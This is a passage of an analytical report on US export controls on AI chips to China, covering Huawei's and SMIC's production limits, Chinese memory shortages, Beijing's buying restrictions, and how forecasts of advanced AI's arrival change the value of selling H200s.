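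Chinese demand is also a poor basis for building a fab that needs many years to earn back its cost, because either government can stop the sales at short notice, as Washington did in 2025 and Beijing in 2026. A company as cautious as TSMC would count such orders at well below their face value. In January 2026 Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*, even though he was talking about customers whose governments wanted the sales to go ahead.

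Chinese orders could matter more in a slump. TSMC has no firm schedule for its additional Arizona investment and says the timing depends on the market. If American cloud companies cut their spending, orders from China might lead TSMC or a memory maker to finish a fab it would otherwise postpone, as SK Hynix postponed M15X. But chips would then be plentiful, so few of those sold to China would displace American orders.

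A lasting, reliable right to sell current chips to China would influence suppliers' building plans more than a batch of licences for old ones. If suppliers planned for a Chinese market worth $50 billion a year, they might have about a tenth more capacity for Nvidia's chips by around 2029. Most of the extra capacity would go to the Chinese customers it was built for. American laboratories would get more chips only if suppliers built more than China bought, or if sales to China stopped after the fabs opened.

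## China's own chip production and whether sales would hold it back

Chip sales to China might slow the growth of China's own chip industry by taking customers from Huawei, even if they would not lead to new factories for American laboratories. That would work only if Chinese chipmakers were short of customers. If they are short of memory, wafers or machines, they will sell everything they can make whether or not Nvidia sells chips in China.

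### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. BIS approved about 880,000 H200s, so delivering them all would have matched Huawei's 2026 production.

Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory available for each type of chip:

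| Chip | Source of memory | Number made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Both versions of the 950 do about half as much arithmetic as an H100. The 950PR's memory runs at a third of the H200's speed, so the chip is better suited to processing a user's request than to generating the answer. The older 910C has a higher rated speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By Epoch AI's figures, chips with foreign memory supply slightly more than 40% of Huawei's 2026 computing power.

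Cambricon, the best-known Chinese AI chip designer after Huawei, aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though its chips are weaker than Huawei's.

The compute section put all Chinese production in 2026 at 630,000 H100-equivalents, which now looks too low. Replacing that estimate with Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone would bring China's stock at the end of the year to about 2.9 million. The approved H200s would then have added 31% instead of 34%, and sped up Chinese research by about 11% instead of 12%.

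### SMIC's wafers and yields

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the processors for most new Ascends. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found that SMIC had improved transistor density but still trailed foreign chipmakers in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

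SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A poor process lowers the yield of large chips most because each is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% on a small phone chip yields only 12% on a processor of the largest printable size. The same defect rate would give about 18% for the 910C's pieces of silicon and 35% for the 950's, which are two-fifths smaller. Huawei probably accepted a slower chip in the 950 so that SMIC could make many more.

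Production is also slow. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three at TSMC for a similar process, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. At the yields just given, making every Ascend in Epoch AI's estimate would take roughly 9,000 wafers a month, or about 14% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Packaging losses would raise that share, while using processors that TSMC made earlier would lower it.

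In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's wafer capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. In *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, James (2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter and was raising prices.

The two views are compatible. Huawei gets priority for memory and has a strong claim on SMIC's wafers, while smaller designers compete for what remains after Huawei has supplied its own phones and accelerators. Chips with ordinary memory, such as the 950PR, also make wafer supply more important, because Huawei can make them without any HBM.

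### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

HBM is the scarcest input for the best Chinese accelerators. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to start producing HBM3E, the type in the H200, although as few as 20% of its chips worked. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives a range of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT expected limited production by the end of 2026. One person familiar with the tests said its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

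Prices also indicate a shortage. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory became more expensive. Chinese companies were paying several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial sellers.

Foreign memory has hidden much of this weakness. The US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. Other purchases brought China's total to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of this stockpile in 2026.

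H200 sales would give China far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than it can make. The 880,000 approved chips contain about five times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese suppliers in 2026. Chinese companies would get that memory already attached to a fast processor, even though American rules forbid selling it to them separately.

CXMT has plenty of ordinary memory lines but has converted few of them to HBM. SemiAnalysis expects it to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could then produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone. That is only slightly more than it produced in 2026 with the help of foreign stocks and ordinary memory.

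### Progress on lithography machines

SMIC has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has never licensed ASML to ship one to China. SMIC prints its finest layers with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, passing each wafer through them several times. The extra passes take time and create more chances for a defect. Patel and colleagues note that one older ASML model, the NXT:1980, can make 7-nanometre-class chips, and that some SMIC sites could still import it in 2025.

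Chinese firms are trying to build both DUV and EUV machines. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a Chinese DUV machine. In December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A fab would then need many reliable machines, so Epoch AI expects little help from Chinese lithography before 2030.

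Until then, Huawei plans to increase speed by putting more silicon into each package and linking more chips together. From 2030 it also plans to stack one layer of Ascend circuits on top of another. US controls don't cover most of the stacking equipment, but stacking hot, powerful processors is much harder than stacking memory.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most published estimates of Huawei's production were too low:

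| Source | Date of estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | none given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
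| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department's figure was a quarter of the number of finished chips, but it may have been closer to the number Chinese factories could make alone. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend processors for Huawei, which bought them through a front company in breach of the controls, and Samsung supplied much of the memory.

Patel and colleagues expected China to have enough domestic HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. Their forecast for the total number of chips was too low because it left out ordinary memory, which they considered unsuitable for leading models but Huawei used for half of its chips.

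The Council on Foreign Relations called a doubling of its middle forecast for Huawei's production "aggressive", but Huawei matched the Council's high forecast in 2025 and was halfway between the middle and high forecasts in 2026. The Council expected Huawei to produce under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 in its middle forecast and about 4% in its high forecast, and Epoch AI estimates just under 4%. The Council underestimated Huawei's ability to find parts but was about right on the size of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

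In September 2026 Huawei also moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the state-run *Global Times*. If the chip doubles the 950's speed as planned, it will do arithmetic about as fast as an H200. But the launch date doesn't show how many chips Huawei will make. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reports that CXMT delayed an earlier generation of HBM to the second half of 2026.

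### Would Nvidia's sales take orders from Huawei?

Huang and David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected home market. In their view, selling Nvidia chips to China keeps Chinese developers using American technology and denies Huawei the revenue it needs to improve and compete abroad. McGuire replies that the Chinese government will pursue self-sufficiency whatever America sells, and that equipment controls limit Huawei's output.

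The controls moved sales to Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The broker Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia would have 8% and Huawei 50% in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has since said that the company's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

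A larger market share does not mean that Huawei made more chips than it otherwise would have. With HBM so scarce, Huawei could not have filled many more orders in 2026. Chinese buyers wanted more chips than they could get, and Huawei's price rises in September did not suggest that it was struggling to find customers. H200 sales would therefore have shortened the queue for Ascends and perhaps lowered their price, but Huawei's output would have stayed about the same.

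Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If competition from the H200 had cut Huawei's prices by a fifth, the company would have lost $2.4 billion in revenue. That is about a tenth of the roughly $25 billion it spent on research across all its businesses in 2024, and the government could have replaced the money.

H200 sales could have a larger effect if Chinese companies have fixed budgets. The approved H200s would have cost about $24 billion, twice Huawei's expected AI chip revenue, and a company that spent its budget on them might have cancelled its orders for Huawei's Ascend chips. But each cancelled order would also have reduced the computing power that China gained from the sale.

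This trade-off is less strict over several years. An order lost today can leave Huawei with less experience and fewer programmers to improve its chips later, even if China's compute rises in the meantime. Huang's argument about software is therefore stronger than his argument about revenue. In September 2026 Huawei claimed only 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei's software to improve as it is used more, because leading laboratories find its faults and help fix them. DeepSeek's work to run V4 on Huawei chips is an early example.

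Selling H200s to China would slow improvements to the software for Huawei's Ascend chips if laboratories used H200s instead. But laboratories already prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, and Huawei has still shipped more than 1,000 large systems of linked chips to over 370 customers. Enough Chinese companies now have Ascends for the software to keep improving, though probably more slowly than if Nvidia's chips were unavailable.

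### Beijing's restrictions on buying American chips

Huang's strategy also needs the Chinese government to let companies buy. Since mid-2025 it has repeatedly stopped or discouraged them:

| Date | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | said it would allow H20 sales again | summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 |
| August and September 2025 | approved H20 licences | discouraged H20 purchases and told large firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China |
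| November 2025 | left its chip rules unchanged | told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips |
| January 2026 | put the H200 rule into force | told customs officers to keep H200s out, then approved some purchases on conditions |
| May 2026 | had approved sales to ten Chinese companies | still withheld the permission that buyers needed |

Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported most of the Chinese decisions from unnamed sources, because the government rarely publishes such orders. Some H200s were delivered later in the year, but far more stayed in storage in Hong Kong.

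McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. That explanation now looks weak, because Washington then offered the H200, which is more than six times as powerful, and Beijing kept most of those out as well. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but if it had badly wanted American computing power, it would probably have accepted the H200s while it bargained.

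China's requests in the 2025 trade talks seem to fit a drive for self-sufficiency better than a wish to buy finished American chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked for looser controls on HBM, but not for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. More HBM would have given Huawei the missing part it needed to finish the processors it already had.

Sacks came close to accepting this. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that China appeared to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. His admission is more credible because he was defending the decision to allow the sales.

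Despite the refusals, Chinese companies' orders for two million H200s suggest that they preferred Nvidia's chips to Ascends. Sales would have kept many developers on Nvidia's chips if companies had been free to choose, but the government was willing to give up computing power to prevent that.

### Chinese investment before and after the controls

China's effort to make its own chips began long before October 2022. In 2014 the government created a national investment fund for the industry, often called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion). It added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019. SMIC was shipping a 7-nanometre chip for Bitcoin mining by 2021, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best accelerators.

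SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, has tracked how spending changed across all fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones. Most of the money went to older process nodes.

| Year | Equipment sales to China | Main new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $13.5 billion | US blacklists Huawei |
| 2020 | $18.7 billion | US cuts Huawei off from TSMC and blacklists SMIC |
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | no major change |
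| 2022 | $28.3 billion | first China-wide controls on chips and equipment |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | Japan and the Netherlands add equipment controls; US tightens its own |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | US adds HBM controls |

China's spending on chip production more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, before the US restricted Nvidia's sales to China as a whole. This fits McGuire's argument, since freely available American chips did not stop the investment. But the US had already placed separate restrictions on Huawei and SMIC, and a worldwide chip shortage made new fabs attractive everywhere.

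The 75% rise from 2022 to 2024 fits the claim that export controls speed up China's own chip production. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. Huawei's 2024 spending was about 15% of all equipment sales to China. In May 2024, the government created a third Big Fund of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), which put $2 billion into CXMT.

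However, a company that cannot use TSMC has a reason to build fabs even if Nvidia sells freely in China. Some of the spending on equipment was stockpiling. The US usually signals new equipment controls in advance, and Japan and the Netherlands have often followed months later or not at all. Chinese firms used those gaps to order years' worth of machines. Equipment controls can therefore raise equipment sales for a while, and such a rise is weak evidence about the effect of controls on Nvidia's chips.

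More recently, Chinese demand for domestic chips has also raised SMIC's profit. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion and quotes observers who say that the move to Chinese chips is irreversible whether the US tightens or relaxes its rules, though state media have an interest in saying so. SMIC's profit of $479 million in the previous quarter was also small compared with its $7.3 billion of capital spending in 2024, so it still relies on other funding to expand.

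### Why there is no clean comparison

A researcher would want one period when the US restricted only chips and another when it restricted only equipment to separate the two arguments. The October 2022 package restricted both on the same day, and so did the revision a year later. ChatGPT's release soon after the first package also raised demand for accelerators everywhere. Huawei's growth could come from any of these causes.

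Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China from April to July 2025 without a matching change to the equipment rules, so this episode comes closer to showing how chip sales alone affect Chinese production. Cambricon's revenue rose by 59% from the first quarter to the second, but the block may not explain the rise, because first-quarter revenue was already more than forty times that of a year earlier. Huawei's output that year depended on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the block could do little to raise it.

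In January 2026 the US government loosened its export rules for chips but left those for chipmaking equipment unchanged. This would have been a good test of whether Nvidia's return hurt Huawei, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. The results therefore don't show what would happen if Chinese companies could buy freely for several years.

### When new Chinese capacity could produce chips

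Construction times make the comparison harder still, because new fabs respond to a policy only years later. Recent Chinese projects have taken about three years:

| Project | Started | First production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced-chip company in Shanghai | late 2016 | late 2019 | 3 years |
| CXMT's first memory fab in Hefei | 2016 | 2019 | about 3 years |
| Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen | 2022 | late 2025 (target for the first) | 3 to 3½ years |
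| CXMT's HBM3E, in existing fabs | after the December 2024 controls | end of 2026 (target) | up to 2 years |

CXMT was working on HBM before the December 2024 controls, so its full lead time is longer than two years.

Most of SMIC's current advanced capacity comes from decisions made before October 2022. In May 2020, state funds agreed to invest $2.25 billion in SMIC's Shanghai company, which planned to expand from 6,000 advanced wafers a month to 35,000. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's total advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, so the earlier plan could account for more than three-quarters of it. SMIC also announced four large fabs for older chips between 2020 and August 2022.

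It is harder to tell when Huawei decided to build its fabs, because those dates are secret. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that building work at its Shenzhen sites had begun in 2022, which suggests that planning started before the October 2022 controls. It also reported that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was due to open by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. A fab approved in response to the controls would have started production around the end of 2025, so little of Huawei's output before 2026 could have come from such a fab.

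The same three years, plus SMIC's eight-month production cycle, give a rough timetable for later decisions:

| Event that might prompt a new fab | First wafers | First finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| HBM controls, December 2024 | late 2027 | mid-2028 |
| H20 block, April 2025 | spring 2028 | end of 2028 |
| Remote-access rule and Nvidia's halt, November 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2030 |

Chinese firms could move faster by installing stockpiled machines in an empty building. Even if they decided to do this now, they might produce their first wafers by the end of 2027. They could also take longer, because they must find restricted machines and raise poor yields. Memory for the finished chips would have to be ready at the same time.

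Demand for Huawei's chips could start to limit its output around the end of the decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers would expand enough by 2030 for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, 14 to 20 times as many as in 2026. Foreign chips could then take orders that Huawei could have filled. The H200 would compete poorly by then, because Huawei plans to start selling a chip twice as fast in late 2028. Foreign sales would hold Huawei back only if Washington allowed exports of much newer chips and Beijing let companies buy them.

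## Forecasts: how the answer depends on when advanced AI arrives

The value of an export control depends on when advanced AI arrives. If AI becomes powerful enough within about two years to change the balance between China and the United States, existing chips and the output of existing fabs will determine how much compute each side has. If that happens in the mid-2030s, the H200s now in dispute will be obsolete, and the size of each country's chip industry will matter much more.

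### Does chip policy come too late?

In 2025 the researcher David Manheim argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that policy on chip production matters little, whether advanced AI comes soon or late. If it comes soon, new fabs and power plants would come too late, since they would change little before 2028. If AI only adds a few percentage points a year to economic growth, models will spread everywhere long before either country gains a decisive lead, and the countries that use AI most will benefit most. He also doubted that export controls could stop chips from reaching China, and thought they worked like a tax that raises the price for Chinese buyers.

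A forum member who works on chip export policy replied that Manheim had left out the years in between. He thought China might catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but probably not before, so controls could work from 2025 to 2035 and leave an advantage afterwards. He also rejected the split between owning chips and using AI, because a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI agents, even if both countries' models are equally good. He added that leaky controls can still be costly, just as sanctions forced Russia to sell its oil at a discount.

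Manheim accepted that if advanced AI was two to six years away, it mattered a great deal which companies led. But he thought that smuggling and rental would defeat the controls, and that companies had already planned the fabs that would matter. After 2035, he expected Chinese investment to swamp Western production.

Erich Grunewald disputed the timetable. He put chip design at up to two years and a fab at two to four, which leaves room for a decision made now to change each country's compute five or six years later. He then separated the two kinds of control:

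- Controls on chips affect AI systems within one to two years, because a buyer needs 6 to 12 months to get and install the chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them.
- Controls on chipmaking machines affect chip output after several years and AI systems a year or two after that, so a rule made in 2025 would start to affect models around 2030.

Manheim agreed with both estimates, but pointed out that 2030 was too late for anyone who expected the decisive events in 2029. Grunewald also persuaded him that rented compute is a poor substitute for owned chips, partly because the US government could cut off access to it. Manheim then added a note to his original post saying that chip export controls probably would matter, even if production policy might not.

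Events have since strengthened Grunewald's point about rental, which the November 2026 rule restricted, and Manheim's point about machines. Grunewald had cited a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI would code better than any human in 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. New equipment controls could hardly affect Chinese models by then, but chip sales could.

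### The case for selling if superintelligence is far off

*If superintelligence isn't imminent* (February 2026), a Brookings commentary, treats the arrival date of advanced AI as the main issue. It draws on a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or reach a long plateau. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They argued that if it is achievable, rivals could not copy it quickly, so the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain.

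The Brookings commentary accepts that logic but expects the plateau. It argues that a blockade that delayed China by a few years made sense when superintelligence seemed only a few years away. By early 2026, it says, larger models were bringing only modest gains, leading models had become hard to tell apart, and progress was coming from useful applications such as coding tools, which Chinese developers could also build. It cites Zhipu's GLM-5, which it describes as a strong coding model that relied entirely on Chinese chips. Controls would then deprive American firms of a large market and help Huawei fill it, with little benefit.

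Results from 2026 contradict the premise of a plateau. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from METR's tests of public models. AI struggled with school mathematics competitions in 2024, but in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field.

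Even METR's lowest estimate shows some acceleration, but the size is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders have reason to want that evidence because the company supports export controls and was preparing to go public.

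A comparison with an earlier forecast also counts against a plateau. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. Progress at that rate is still rapid, because the scenario was one of the fastest forecasts, though Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work.

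Brookings's doubt that sheer scale drives progress is better supported. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Chips are no less important as a result, because AI assistants run on them.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier that autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. One of his reasons was Anthropic's claim that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. He also argued that AI research suits current models better than mathematics does,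 because mathematicians want new concepts, while AI researchers mainly want any change that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can test each one.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the earliest dates. The table also includes forecasts by Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, as reported in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

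| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow a government | one in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
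| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | median of 2040 |

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The forecasts also cover different milestones, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ on the same question by a factor of about 2.5.

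The early forecasts are not independent, because Lifland and colleagues call the METR report their most important single source and Dwarkesh Patel cites it too. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group now infers. Forecast dates that change this quickly are a poor basis for any policy that works only if one of them is correct.

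### Why a long wait may favour China

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel described how the passage of time could favour either country. American laboratories were turning compute into revenue, which pays for more compute, and he thought China had not built enough data centres to do the same. He expected the gap between American and Chinese models to grow if this continued. If data centres earned disappointing returns, however, American spending would not pay off, while China would be building a complete chip supply chain of its own.

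He was confident that China would make all parts of its DUV lithography machines by 2030, and guessed that it might produce about 100 a year. He also expected working Chinese EUV machines by then, but not in large numbers, since ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. At that pace, Chinese EUV machines would make chips in volume around the mid-2030s.

Dwarkesh Patel summed this up by saying that the United States wins if AI comes fast and China wins if it comes slowly. Dylan Patel agreed only in part, because he thought the United States could win even without human-level AI. He also said that estimates for 2035 had very large margins of error.

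Rhodium Group has estimated how policy would change the gap by 2030. Its looser scenario lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large American cloud companies. Its strict scenario enforces the limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | 2030, strong growth |
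|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

With a weight of 0.4 on compute, the strict policy would raise the ratio of American to Chinese research speed by 24% in 2027. In 2030 it would raise the ratio by 63% if Chinese output grew slowly and by 23% if it grew quickly. These figures support the claim in the forum exchange that controls can stay effective well past the next year or two. But they reflect several policies combined, so H200 sales account for only part of the difference.

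The later advanced AI arrives, the more China's own chip production matters. A late arrival is therefore a better argument for restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China than for selling it finished chips. But if a ban on chip sales also speeds up the growth of China's chip industry, the ban could help the United States in 2028 and hurt it in 2038.

### One sale and three arrival dates

Advanced AI here means AI that can do a leading laboratory's research without people. The table below assumes that all 880,000 approved H200s reach Chinese laboratories at the start of 2027, and that without the sale China's stock of chips would grow from 2.9 million H100-equivalents to about 4 million by the start of 2028. By 2032, the stock without the sale could be between 10 million and 50 million, depending on how fast Chinese production grows. The table also assumes that the American stock more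 than doubles during 2027, and compute again has a weight of 0.4.

| Effect of the sale | Advanced AI in 2028 | In 2032 | In 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute in China | Chinese research about 8% faster | 1% to 3% faster | none, chips retired |
| Delayed American orders | American research up to 0.5% slower | close to none | none |
| Profit spent on better chips | close to none | American research up to 0.5% faster | small |
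| New fabs built for Chinese demand | none open in time | a few, if sales continue for years | more, if sales continue for years |
| Less business and software for Huawei | close to none | small | possibly the largest effect |

The percentages for 2032 assume that the H200s are still running. Dylan Patel argues that scarce supply and better models keep old chips valuable, so this assumption may hold. The entries for 2038 are guesses about direction, since nobody can forecast the Chinese chip industry that far ahead.

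The sale would have a limited effect even if advanced AI arrived in 2028. Grunewald estimates that a model developed on chips ordered in January 2027 would appear between early 2028 and mid-2029. If AI systems that can do AI research arrive in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the new chips would mostly run experiments and existing models.

A government that doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive can ask how large the sale's long-term benefit would have to be to offset the harm if it arrives early. This can be calculated using Erdil's 20% as the chance of an early arrival. If a percentage point matters equally at any date, a 2% loss to Chinese research in the other 80% of cases would balance the 8% gain in the early case. To slow Chinese research by 2%, the sale would have to leave China with about 5% less compute in the long run. If the chance of an early arrival is 50%, it would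 have to leave China with 19% less.

Selling China one batch of H200s would be unlikely to reduce its later compute by even 5%, because a shortage of memory, rather than of customers, limits Huawei's output until about the end of the decade. Many years of open sales might reduce it by that much. But Washington cannot take back chips once China has them, while it can still allow sales later, when Huawei starts to need the customers. The downside of waiting is that Chinese developers would write more of their software for Huawei's chips.

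### Does an early lead compound?

If AI speeds up AI research, the country with the better AI may pull further ahead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers, using a version of the theory section's formula:

1. Overall progress has doubled, but it comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
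2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two have equal weight, labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times the old level.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which is consistent with the estimate. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. The second step is also sensitive to the weight on compute. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, labour would have had to grow only three- to sixfold.

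A large gain in labour does not by itself make progress keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about as fast as research effort, which implies that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. Suppose AI does all the labour on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes research about 1.5 times as fast if compute has a weight of 0.4. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes about a third longer, and progress slows. If better algorithms also halve the compute each experiment needs, research speed doubles and progress stays steady. Progress accelerates only if new ideas are easier to find than this estimate implies, or if the laboratory keeps adding chips.

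Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree on a similar question. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect AI to keep speeding up research if compute stays fixed, while Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not once AI does all the research. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year, but Anthropic's stock of chips is growing, so that finding doesn't establish what would happen without new ones.

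A lead can grow in other ways. If both countries' progress doubles in speed and China stays seven months behind, those seven months contain as much progress as fourteen did before. Revenue also helps the leaders. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that these two companies earn more from each chip than their rivals do and can therefore outbid them for new ones.

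Chinese laboratories are pursuing the same methods. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully and that Tencent's chief AI scientist speaks openly about AI that improves itself. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably also steal the training recipe for an automated AI researcher developed in the United States, and perhaps the finished model.

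If China stole an American AI model, the United States would lose much of its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in chips. With twelve times China's compute, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario for 2027, the United States could run twelve times as many copies of that model as China could. After such a theft, each additional chip sold to China would let it run more AI researchers as good as America's own.
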